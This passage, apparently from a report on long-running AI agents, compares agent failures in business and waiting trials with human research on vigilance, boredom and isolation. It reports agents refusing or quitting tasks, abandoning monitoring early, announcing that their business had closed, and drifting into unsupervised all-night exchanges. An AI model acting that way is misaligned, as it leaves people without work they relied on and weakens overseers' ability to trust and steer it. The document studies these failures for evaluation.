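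The company kept adjusting the setup throughout, so the two phases are not clearly separated. Comparing them supports the claim that the later setup as a whole worked better, but not that newer models had fixed the failures of phase one.

Some odd episodes in these better-connected trials happened when no person was answering. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents wrote that their achievement had lasted 12 hours 47 minutes. Both used the same model, so neither was well placed to notice that the other had drifted. Anthropic eventually stopped the chats with firmer prompts.

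In another case from the *Safety Report*, customers were asking for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could issue, and the staff had not replied. The agent acting as chief executive recorded more than thirty minutes without a response and wrote about a "nuclear" payment crisis and the annihilation of its business empire. It also created many notes and tasks that served no practical purpose.

A human cashier who can't issue refunds and can't reach the manager may also get agitated. A comparison should count the useful and pointless actions that the agent and the cashier each took while waiting for a reply. Published excerpts can't establish that a lack of replies causes such episodes, because they leave out the nights and delays when nothing strange happened. Someone with Andon Labs' complete logs could settle this by comparing the rate of incidents when staff were replying with the rate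 when they were not.

### A shop and a café in late 2026

In Andon Labs' more recent trials, agents run larger businesses and manage human employees. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it.

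"Forgot" explains only part of what happened. Luna knew about the lateness, because it had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months. It took no contractual action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit. That message reminded Luna of the policy and strongly hinted that someone wanted a decision. The problem was memory if the reminder alone would have been enough, but if Luna also needed the hint, it may have been lenient, as Claudius was with discounts.

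Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. This is another estimate, but it is unusually easy to check, because a researcher could show the same attendance record and policy to a few dozen shop managers and ask each when they would have acted.

An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Baristas do the physical work and take instructions through Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the agent's context window, so it no longer had that information when it placed new ones.

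That could well explain duplicate orders, but it doesn't fit the tomatoes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account from Andon Labs that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. These were bad decisions about a kitchen that Mona knew only through messages. A fair human comparison would be a manager who had never visited the café, who might order the eggs too.

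The café's sales have probably fallen. It took in $5,700 in roughly its first four weeks, or about $200 a day. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. That is a large drop unless customers were spending more than $20 each.

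The café's falling sales are weak evidence that the agent got worse with time. The café opened to international press coverage, and some early customers presumably came out of curiosity. A café with a human manager would have lost them too. A better measure of decline is Mona's own work, such as the share of bread orders that arrived on time and in the right quantity each month.

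## The human record on watching and waiting: the vigilance decrement

Knowing how quickly people get worse over time helps in judging whether an agent like Mona did. Psychologists have studied this most closely in people watching for rare signals, whose decline is called the vigilance decrement. It is fast and well established, but much of it seems to come from changes in what people report or attend to, rather than in what they can see. Most of the evidence comes from sessions of minutes or hours, whereas Mona had been managing the café for months.

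### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more blips as their watches went on. They seemed highly motivated, so the Royal Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes the test he devised. A black pointer moved 0.3 inches around a blank clock face once a second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key. A session lasted two hours, or about 7,200 steps of the pointer.

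Participants detected far fewer double steps in the second half hour than in the first, and detection then fell more gradually until the end. Experiments with many other tasks have produced similar curves. According to See, the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Under especially demanding conditions, the decline can appear within the first few minutes, according to a review from the US National Academies.

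Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field's first 75 years. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment by another researcher, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

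Researchers can easily introduce these remedies into a human baseline by accident. If a researcher phones a participant to ask how things are going, the interruption may restore the participant's attention. The automatic reminders in Vending-Bench might have a similar effect on a person, since each one interrupts the player as well as urging them to continue. The interruption might help even if the urging does nothing. Even if human players get the same reminders as the agent, the reminders may not affect a person and a language model in the same way.

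### Missing a signal and declining to report it

When a watcher detects fewer signals, they may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms (reports of signals that weren't there) as well as hits (reports of signals that were).

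*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to the theory. Every event gives the watcher some evidence of a signal. Signals give more on average, but perception is noisy, so an ordinary step of the pointer sometimes looks long and a double step sometimes looks ordinary. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

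Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from non-signals, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. If both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions with the same spread, the formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

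c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A c of zero means the watcher favours neither answer, and a positive c means the watcher is reluctant to report.

Suppose that a watcher begins by detecting 85% of signals, with false alarms on 5% of the other events. Since z(85%) is 1.04 and z(5%) is −1.64, d′ is 2.68 and c is 0.30. The table compares this starting point with two ways in which the watcher's performance might change. (The numbers are invented.)

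| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, if the watcher has become more reluctant | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, if the watcher looks away a fifth of the time | 68% | 4% | 2.22 | 0.64 |

The reluctant watcher now misses 30% of signals instead of 15%, yet d′ has barely changed. This watcher can still tell signals from non-signals almost as well as at the start, but has become much less willing to report a signal. Whether that is worse performance depends on the job, because false alarms have also fallen by more than half. That drop would be welcome if each false alarm meant evacuating a building.

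The watcher in the last row looks away 20% of the time but is otherwise as perceptive and as willing to report as at the start. Hits and false alarms both fall by a fifth, so the formulas give a lower d′ and a higher c. Klein and Feltmate warn that a period without any responses is hard to distinguish from a loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that checks invoices for errors. If it flags fewer bad invoices in its third week, an evaluator should find out whether it also flags fewer good ones. If so, the agent may have become more cautious about flagging invoices or begun skipping them, and its logs should show which. If it flags more good ones, it has become worse at telling the two apart. An evaluator who counts only missed errors can't distinguish these cases.

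### Which of them changes during a watch

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a compromise that Raja Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s. He concluded that the criterion became stricter in all kinds of task, but that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone.

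In 1995 See and colleagues challenged the compromise with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. The largest average, 0.91, came from slow tasks in which the watcher had nothing to hold in memory, where Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss, but only seven conditions were of that type. The 0.71 is hard to translate into missed signals because See and colleagues divided each change by the error term for the effect of time, not by the spread between people. An earlier review gives a more intuitive figure of roughly 20% for the drop in d′ where that drop was significant.

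The main objection to the meta-analysis is that people in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms. According to Thomson and colleagues, whose argument is discussed by Klein and Feltmate and by Skinner and Giesbrecht, this can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. In an invented example, a watcher's true d′ stays at 3.0 while c rises from 1.0 in the early period to 1.5 in the later one, so hits fall from 69% to 50%. The expected number of false alarms per hundred non-signals falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and a researcher who observes a hundred non-signals in each period may well count no false alarms in either. Since z(0%) is infinite, the researcher has to replace the zero, perhaps with half a false alarm. The estimated d′ then falls from 3.08 to 2.58, even though the true value has not changed.

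Thomson and colleagues also had participants watch for words that named four-legged animals. One group's list included other animals as lures, to provoke more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the analysis covered all the words. When it covered only the targets and the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

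Newer studies vary the strength of the signals to distinguish lost sensitivity from lapses of attention. People who have lost sensitivity should have trouble mainly with weak signals, while those whose attention has lapsed will miss strong ones too. One such study found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset and found evidence of lapses but not of lost sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 experiment in which the criterion, lapses and guessing changed but sensitivity did not.

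Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* by requiring an answer every time. Participants judged whether each image in a stream had appeared for a short or a long time, so the researchers could tell a judgment of "short" from a failure to respond. The criterion became stricter over blocks of about five minutes, with no detectable change in sensitivity. Failures to respond also increased but did not drive the shift.

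Klein and Feltmate think such results don't show that sensitivity never falls, and they recommend repeating the older comparisons with better methods. Still, the evidence for a stricter criterion is now much stronger than the evidence for lost sensitivity. A human participant who misses more problems in the second hour of an agent's task may still be just as able to recognise them.

### Why watchers decline

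The measurements do not show why someone becomes reluctant or stops paying attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main theories, which differ even on whether watching is too hard or too easy.

According to the depletion theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replenish it. In support of this theory, some studies find that performance declines more steeply on more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. According to the underload theory, the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. This can explain why people sometimes do worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once. Each theory may be right about different tasks. One study found a pronounced decline under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although other studies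 have not always replicated this.

Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute online task and interrupted it 15 times to ask where their attention had been. From the first third of the task to the last, a measure of accuracy fell by about 7%. Ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%, but only from 1.44 to 1.82 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48). The task required students to press a key for almost every digit and hold back for one rare digit, so some of their errors may have been failures to stop a habitual response, which isn't a problem for someone watching a radar screen.

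Another theory is that people keep their ability but stop thinking the task is worth the effort. Mostly without being aware of it, they weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. If this opportunity-cost theory is right, motivation should make a large difference. The evidence is mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards have improved performance only in brief bursts, and the RAF's operators got worse even though they apparently cared a great deal about finding submarines.

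In the student experiment, Schwartzman and colleagues asked the students afterwards how motivated they had been. They did not try to increase motivation, although Lupiáñez and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that doing so reduces the decline. Students who gave higher ratings showed a smaller rise in mind wandering and steadier response times, but their accuracy did not fall significantly less. Some students may also have rated their motivation as low because they knew they had done badly.

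The decline could also be a reasonable response to experience. People may begin a watch expecting more signals than come, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. If so, training can create part of the later decline. In the experiment reported in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018), targets made up 25% of trials in a ten-minute practice session but only about 3% in the main task. Participants therefore had good reason to lower their expectations, whether or not they were getting tired.

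That experiment is still useful because its conditions were unusually close to those of a solitary, low-feedback task. Participants sat alone for 40 minutes without their phones, received no feedback after the practice session and did not know how long the task would last. They looked at two letters on opposite parts of a screen and decided whether the combination signalled a collision between vehicles. Eye tracking showed growing delays between looking at the first letter and the second, and between seeing the second letter and responding. Gartenberg and colleagues interpret these delays as tiny interruptions in thinking that become more frequent the longer the task goes on.

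Eye tracking can also check the simplest explanation, that the watcher was looking somewhere else. For an agent, the equivalent check is easy, because a complete log contains everything the harness sent to the model. It is harder for people, because an evaluator may know that an alert appeared on a participant's monitor without knowing whether the participant was looking at it.

Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain every case, and Lupiáñez and colleagues agree. Jumping spiders show a decline in vigilance very similar to the human one, and caffeine reduces it, so a theory based on human daydreaming is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But dolphins continued to detect tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

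### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that psychologists have wrongly blamed the watcher for the decrement, and holds the designers of displays and jobs responsible. In Hancock's view, watchers in experiments have a long, tedious task imposed on them, and reducing effort is a sensible adaptation to bad conditions. Hancock compares the decrement to an iatrogenic disease, meaning one caused by medical treatment.

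Some evidence from more realistic work supports this view. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, points out that the familiar curve rests almost entirely on simple tasks. It cites an early critic, Elliott, who noted that close simulations of radar or sonar searches had never found a decline of that shape. Performance sometimes deteriorated slowly during two-hour watches, but more often it did not deteriorate at all. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of people checking mammograms for signs of cancer, in which sensitivity did not decline.

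Hemmerich and colleagues nevertheless argue that the decrement also occurs outside the laboratory. Drivers of partly automated cars become worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and researchers have found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. These findings don't really contradict Hancock, since employers can impose tedious monitoring just as psychologists can.

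If bad conditions cause the decline, as Hancock argues, a matched baseline should measure that decline, but a working-arrangement baseline should include the breaks or second watcher that a sensible designer would add.

### From half an hour to several weeks

See writes that sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks at a time without detecting a significant signal. No vigilance curve covers watches that long, and extending one from a two-hour experiment would be a mistake, because detection performance drops mostly in the first half hour and then levels off.

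Breaks make such a projection even less reliable. If a half-hour rest can restore much of a watcher's performance, a night's sleep presumably can too. A person who works normal shifts for three weeks should therefore show many short declines and recoveries rather than one long decline. Practice may even improve performance from day to day. At a 1961 symposium, one researcher described observers who made more correct detections and fewer false ones on the second day than on the first.

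The smooth curve also describes groups better than individuals. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the usual formulas rarely fit one person's performance over time. If the only human participant in a trial gets worse on Tuesday and recovers on Wednesday, that is no reason to think something unusual happened.

A hit rate also can't be calculated for a real watch in which no signals appear. An evaluator could plant test signals, but one a day for three weeks gives only 21, too few to trace any one person's decline. Planting more would change the task by making signals less rare. This is a good reason to record false alarms and missed routine checks as well, because both accumulate even when no signals appear.

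Vigilance research is also a poor baseline for some of the failures in agent trials. Mackworth's participants missed double steps of a clock hand, which is not comparable to an agent announcing that its business has closed or contacting the FBI. The decrement is a reasonable comparison for an agent that overlooks a late delivery or a stale price. An agent that refuses to continue should be compared with people who get bored and quit, and evidence about isolation may be more relevant to one that writes despairing messages.

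### SentinelBench: agents that have to wait

Some agents do have tasks much like Mackworth's. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Microsoft Research, tested agents on 100 tasks in which the main difficulty is waiting for the right moment. The agents used imitations of ten kinds of website, including an email client and a stock-trading site, where scripted events happened whatever the agent did. Each task lasted up to ten minutes, and the agent submitted a form to notify the user when it was finished.

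Thirty-eight tasks only required the agent to watch, for instance until a share price reached a certain level. Another 42 required it to act, such as by opening conversations to look for an attachment or applying for a suitable job. In the remaining 20, the event it was waiting for never happened, and the agent passed only if it was still waiting at the end. Without these 20, an agent could score well on the watching tasks by always announcing success just before time ran out.

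Maldaner and colleagues gave each model one of two ways to wait. A "sleep" tool paused the agent for a chosen number of seconds, after which it had to look at the page again. A "wait-for" tool compared the page with an earlier copy once a second and asked the language model about any new changes. The strongest of the three models, GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting, produced these results:

| | Sleep | Wait-for |
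|---|---|---|
| Success when only watching, 10 minutes | 76% | 92% |
| Success when action was required, 10 minutes | 60% | 50% |
| Success when the event never happened, 10 minutes | 70% | 95% |
| Success on all tasks, 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Success on all tasks, 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task, 10 minutes | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median cost per task, 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |

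With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped watching early even though it recognised that the event hadn't happened. In one case it submitted the form to report that it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user by a certain colleague. The scoring treats this like a false alarm, but the message was accurate. The agent had stopped waiting, which is neither poor sensitivity nor a lax criterion. Evaluators need to read the final messages to distinguish stopping early from a false alarm.

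An agent that never reports anything would get a perfect score on the tasks where nothing happens, so a good score on them isn't proof of patience either. GPT-4o, an older model, passed all 20 of these tasks with the sleep tool but only 14% of the tasks that required action.

GPT-5.4 did make more errors when Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes. Its success rate fell by 12 percentage points with the sleep tool and by 6 with the wait-for tool. There were only 100 tasks, apparently attempted once each, so the smaller drop could easily be due to chance and the larger one is only suggestive. Most failures with the sleep tool came from the agent giving up too soon. With the wait-for tool, it was slightly more likely to miss the event.

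Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* reports a much steeper decline on an early version of the benchmark, from October 2025. Agents usually succeeded when the wait was a minute or less, but only 5.6% of the time when it was one or two hours. SentinelStep, a harness feature that adjusts how often the agent checks and returns it to the same saved state each time, raised success to 33.3% at one hour and 38.9% at two. These percentages match one, six and seven successes out of 18, so the slightly better result at two hours may be due to a single task.

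Agents with the sleep tool tended to pause for only five to ten seconds, or not at all, so a longer wait meant more checks, a longer history to read and more chances to give up. An agent with a constant 1% chance of quitting at each check would quit within 20 checks in 18% of tasks and within 80 checks in 55%. These results therefore don't show that waiting itself tires a model, which does nothing while the sleep tool is running. The improvement with SentinelStep suggests that the accumulated history was part of the problem, though the feature also changed the timing of the checks. Running the same number of checks over ten minutes and over 40 would help separate the effect of elapsed time from that of repeated checking.

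Maldaner and colleagues attempted most of the tasks themselves to check that they were feasible, but reported no human scores. Forty minutes would be long enough to include the typical human decline, but people might decline very little on these tasks because most of the events leave a lasting trace. A new email stays in the inbox, whereas Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist. If that holds for SentinelBench, the sleep tool's early exits would look more like a machine-specific failure. The wait-for tool would need a different human comparison, in which the participant can do something else until an alert reports a change on the page.

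## The human record on repetitive work: boredom, distraction and quitting

People who have to wait usually find something else to do if their surroundings allow it. In experiments on tedious tasks, participants have read books, argued about politics, invented extra work and given themselves electric shocks. Boredom is a much better explanation for some of these behaviours than for others. The experiments are short, so they offer little evidence about quitting.

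### What boredom is

In *The Unengaged Mind*, Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues (2012) define boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". On their account, a bored person can't focus on what the activity requires, dwells on that failure and blames the surroundings for it. Attention can settle on thoughts as well as outside things, so someone who daydreams happily while stuffing envelopes isn't bored.

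Westgate and Wilson (2018) argue in *Boring thoughts and bored minds* that boredom has two causes, either of which is enough to produce it. One is a mismatch between a task's demands and a person's available mental resources, which can occur when the task is too hard or too easy. The other is a lack of meaning, when the task serves no goal that the person values. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, people reported more boredom when they had trouble concentrating and when they found the activity less meaningful. Those results are correlations, but experiments support them. For example, the same dull task bored people more when it didn't earn money for charity.

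Both accounts predict that a clerk who checks invoices that rarely contain errors will find this easy work boring if their attention keeps slipping off it. But Westgate and Wilson's account also implies that the clerk's state matters. An alert clerk may be more bored than a tired one, who may have just enough attention for an easy job and none to spare.

If the clerk learns that the firm pays every invoice regardless of what the check finds, Westgate and Wilson would expect boredom even when the clerk has no trouble concentrating. Eastwood and colleagues would say the pointlessness matters only if it keeps the clerk from engaging in something satisfying. The radio agent also gave pointlessness as its reason for trying to quit, saying that nobody was listening, though its stated reason may not be what caused it to try.

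Neither definition mentions supervision. On Westgate and Wilson's account, working unobserved should be more boring if the clerk concludes that nobody needs the work. But an unobserved clerk can read a novel without getting caught, so they may skip more invoices once the supervisor leaves, even if they are no more bored than before.

### The electric shocks

Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, asked people to spend 6 to 15 minutes alone, entertaining themselves only with their thoughts. In the laboratory, participants put away their phones and other belongings and had to stay awake and in their seats. They rated their enjoyment at an average of 5.12 on a nine-point scale. When another group of students tried it at home, 32% admitted to cheating, for instance by checking a phone or getting up. Remote human baselines are likely to have the same problem, probably on a larger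 scale if the task lasts for hours.

The best-known version added a button that delivered an electric shock. Participants tried the shock beforehand and said whether they would pay to avoid another. Of the 42 who said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once during the next 15 minutes. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather shock themselves than be alone with their thoughts.

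Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, looked at the same data and disagreed. Most of the 42 never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. The participants had rated the shock at 4.12 on a scale where 5 was neutral, so it was barely unpleasant. People who shocked themselves also enjoyed the session about as much as those who didn't. Asked for their reasons, 14 of the 18 who pressed the button mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom. In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) wrote that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and that the data had surprised them.

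*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) later tested directly why people shock themselves, analysing 254 participants in four experiments. The shock was adjusted until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment, participants could choose a familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock, and 62 of 70 shocked themselves at least once. Most tried all four options, although people who only wanted a distraction from thinking should have preferred the weakest. In the third experiment, 88% shocked themselves even though one button did nothing. In the fourth, 59% did so, and giving people pleasant or unpleasant topics to think about made no significant difference.

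The most useful result for judging an agent is when people pressed the buttons. Eder and colleagues recorded this in the last two experiments, and in both, people pressed most in the first few minutes and less as time went on. Boredom should build up during a session, so it explains this early peak poorly, and curiosity fits better.

One piece of evidence that curiosity leads people to shock themselves is weaker than it appears. In the second experiment, participants sampled every shock before the session began, and 80% went on to shock themselves, down from 89% in the first. Eder and colleagues report this drop as significant and suggest that the sampling had satisfied some people's curiosity. But their test statistic matches a calculation that treats the 89% as exact, although it came from only 70 people. Allowing for random variation in both groups gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.12,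 so the drop may be due to chance.

Replications have therefore given good support to the finding that people will shock themselves when they have little else to do, but not to the claim that they do it to escape their thoughts. Boredom may matter more in longer and more repetitive sessions. Havermans and colleagues had people watch the same 85-second tennis clip for an hour, and more than 90% gave themselves shocks, 22 on average.

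### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Some simulations in which people supervise uncrewed vehicles are closer to an agent's work in a long trial. In Hart (2010), *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, an MIT thesis, each participant oversaw four vehicles for four hours while software planned the routes. The participant identified targets, approved attacks on hostile ones, answered messages and reviewed the software's plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart deliberately made the job slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Thirty people produced complete data. Each received $125 and a chance to win a $250 gift card for the best performance.

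The participants sat three to a room, each running a separate simulation, with snacks, phones, books and a spare screen connected to the internet. Because they weren't alone, the results are evidence about low workload but can't show what solitude adds.

The required tasks took up 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes. But participants were busy for 11.4% of it, or about 27 minutes, because they revised plans and ordered searches that nobody had asked for. People who had to review the plan every half hour were about as busy as those who had to do it every ten minutes. Hart concluded that people with too little to do create work for themselves.

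Video recordings showed that participants, on average, focused on the simulation for 34% of the session, did something else while keeping their eyes on it for 22%, and ignored it for 44%. The time they spent focused fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), apparently an analysis of the same experiment, reports that reaction times to the system's prompts also generally fell over the four hours. If the experiment is the same, participants responded faster while paying less attention, perhaps because of practice. A fall in attention therefore does not by itself show that someone's work got worse.

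The invented work had mixed results. Busier participants tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well because interventions disrupted the automated schedule. Busier participants also answered questions about the mission less accurately. These are correlations, and finding targets may partly explain why some participants were busier, since each target found created more to do.

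Hart singled out the eight best performers, whose habits differed widely:

| Rank | Focused | Multitasking | Distracted | Busy with the interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |
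| Average of all 30 | 34% | 22% | 44% | 11% |

The winner hardly spoke and concentrated on the screen. The runner-up spent about two hours in a heated political debate with another participant, but looked back at the simulation about 42 times an hour. That participant rarely checked it and did not make the top eight. The frequent glances plausibly explain the runner-up's success, because the vehicles moved so slowly that little could go wrong between them. However, this explanation rests on one person, chosen after the results were known.

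Performance also varied widely between people. Over a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets and five destroyed neither. In an earlier, busier version of the simulation with five hostile targets, nobody destroyed all of them or missed all of them. Hart took this as a sign that low workload makes performance less predictable. Part of the difference arises because a perfect or zero score is more likely with two targets than with five. Even so, a trial that tested only one of these 30 people could have made human performance look excellent or very poor.

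### What happened when the laboratory tried again

The runner-up's habit inspired a follow-up study by the same laboratory. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students each complete two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to look back at the simulation.

The students also invented work. They were busy 14.6% of the time when the task required only 2.1%, a ratio of about seven to one, compared with six to one in Hart's experiment. The distraction result replicated much less well, at 12% compared with Hart's 44%. The students' below-average scores, by US standards, on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom may partly explain this. The follow-up was also very small, and neither percentage would be a safe guess for a new group.

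The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention overall. Some students found them confusing because they were already watching the screen. The most distracted student returned to the simulation more when the chimes were more frequent, and scored above average in that session but below average in the session without chimes. This hints that reminders help people whose attention has already wandered. A harness's automatic reminders could likewise help some human players and irritate others.

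Mkrtchyan and colleagues modelled the chimes on the runner-up, whom they describe as distracted 45% of the time and focused 37%. Hart's table reverses those figures, so one of the reports probably has them swapped.

### Monotonous jobs outside the laboratory

Evidence from real jobs covers longer periods, but boredom is much harder to isolate as a cause. A drone operator may spend most of a 12-hour shift watching and waiting, according to MIT News. The job can also involve night work, isolation from other crews and responsibility for killing people, any of which could affect how well someone works or how long they stay.

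Employers worry about errors more than any other consequence of boredom. *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a nursing article, lists mistakes, harm to patients and lower productivity among the results of boredom. Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which people doing air traffic control tasks reacted more slowly if they reported being very bored. This is a correlation, and doing badly may have made people lose interest. They also cite a 1993 finding that poor planning judgments accounted for a larger percentage of controllers' errors when traffic was light. Controllers didn't necessarily make more planning errors in light traffic, because other kinds of mistake may have become rarer.

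Bored workers also break rules. Charlton and Hertz (1989) found that US Air Force guards regularly did forbidden things to relieve boredom, even though they risked severe penalties and sometimes their jobs. Other workers find variety within the rules. Phillips (2016) reported that bored police officers often made traffic stops when they had nothing else to do. These stops resemble the extra searches in Hart's simulation, but they also inconvenience drivers. An employer who counted only traffic stops might mistake a bored officer for a hard-working one.

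*Workplace boredom coping* reports that workers who coped well with boredom tended to do so in ways more useful to themselves and their employers. The study measured everything at one time, so it can't show that teaching those habits would help other workers.

A four-hour experiment with a payment at the end can't show whether people would miss work or resign. Hart's participants left the room only to go to the toilet, although one slept at the desk for nearly half an hour. People do leave real jobs, and the US Air Force has had great difficulty recruiting and keeping drone pilots, with boredom one of the main reasons. *On the Function of Boredom* describes quitting, daydreaming and moving somewhere else as some of the ways in which boredom pushes people towards new goals. On that view, resigning is an extreme form of the same behaviour as daydreaming. None of this evidence shows how many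 people would abandon a task like an AI agent's in its third week.

### Signs to look for in an agent's log

Both definitions of boredom include an unpleasant experience. An evaluator can't tell from a log whether an agent has one, but can tell whether it behaves as bored people do. The table lists four such behaviours, each with something to count and another explanation to check first.

| Behaviour | Example in people | What to count for an agent | Another explanation |
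|---|---|---|---|
| Less activity | Operators ignored the simulation for 44% of the session | Useful actions per hour, compared with the work waiting | There was less to do |
| Skipped checks | One debater rarely looked back at the screen | Checks missed, out of all those due | The instruction to check had left the context window |
| Novelty seeking | Operators ordered searches nobody had asked for | Actions the task did not require, by hour | The agent was learning what its tools do |
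| Leaving | Drone pilots left the service | Refusals and announcements that the work is over | The agent believed it had finished |

Timing helps separate these explanations. If an agent tries every tool in its first hour and then settles down, it resembles Eder and colleagues' participants at the shock buttons, and exploration is the likelier explanation. If unneeded actions become more common in the second week, long after the agent has used every tool, exploration is a poor explanation. The harness may still be responsible if it requires an action on every turn, because an agent or a person under that rule will do pointless work when nothing needs doing.

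Activity and useful work need separate counts. Hart's participants did six times as much as the task required, and a log of their clicks would have made them look diligent. Only the video showed that they ignored the screen for nearly half the session. An agent usually has no phone or second monitor, so any comparable distraction would have to appear in its output, for example as long messages unrelated to the job. A human player's interface log omits distractions that an agent's full transcript would include, so the agent will look more distracted if an evaluator compares the two directly.

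Leaving is the hardest of the four to compare, partly because a harness can call an agent again after it refuses to continue. People in experiments also usually want to be paid, which gives them a reason to stay that is unrelated to the task. If researchers pay only those who finish, participants in a human baseline may sit through hours of work they would have abandoned in an ordinary job, and the agent's refusals will look stranger than they are.

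## The human record on isolation: polar stations, simulated space missions and solitary work

Some of the messages that agents have written while nobody was answering are hard to explain by boredom, though boredom may explain why an agent stops working. One agent wrote about the annihilation of its business empire after half an hour without a reply. The obvious human comparison is with isolated people, whom psychologists have studied in experiments since the 1950s. Many screened volunteers felt worse in isolation and some left early, but reports of serious breakdown are rare. Hardly any of the evidence concerns people who worked alone for more than a few days.

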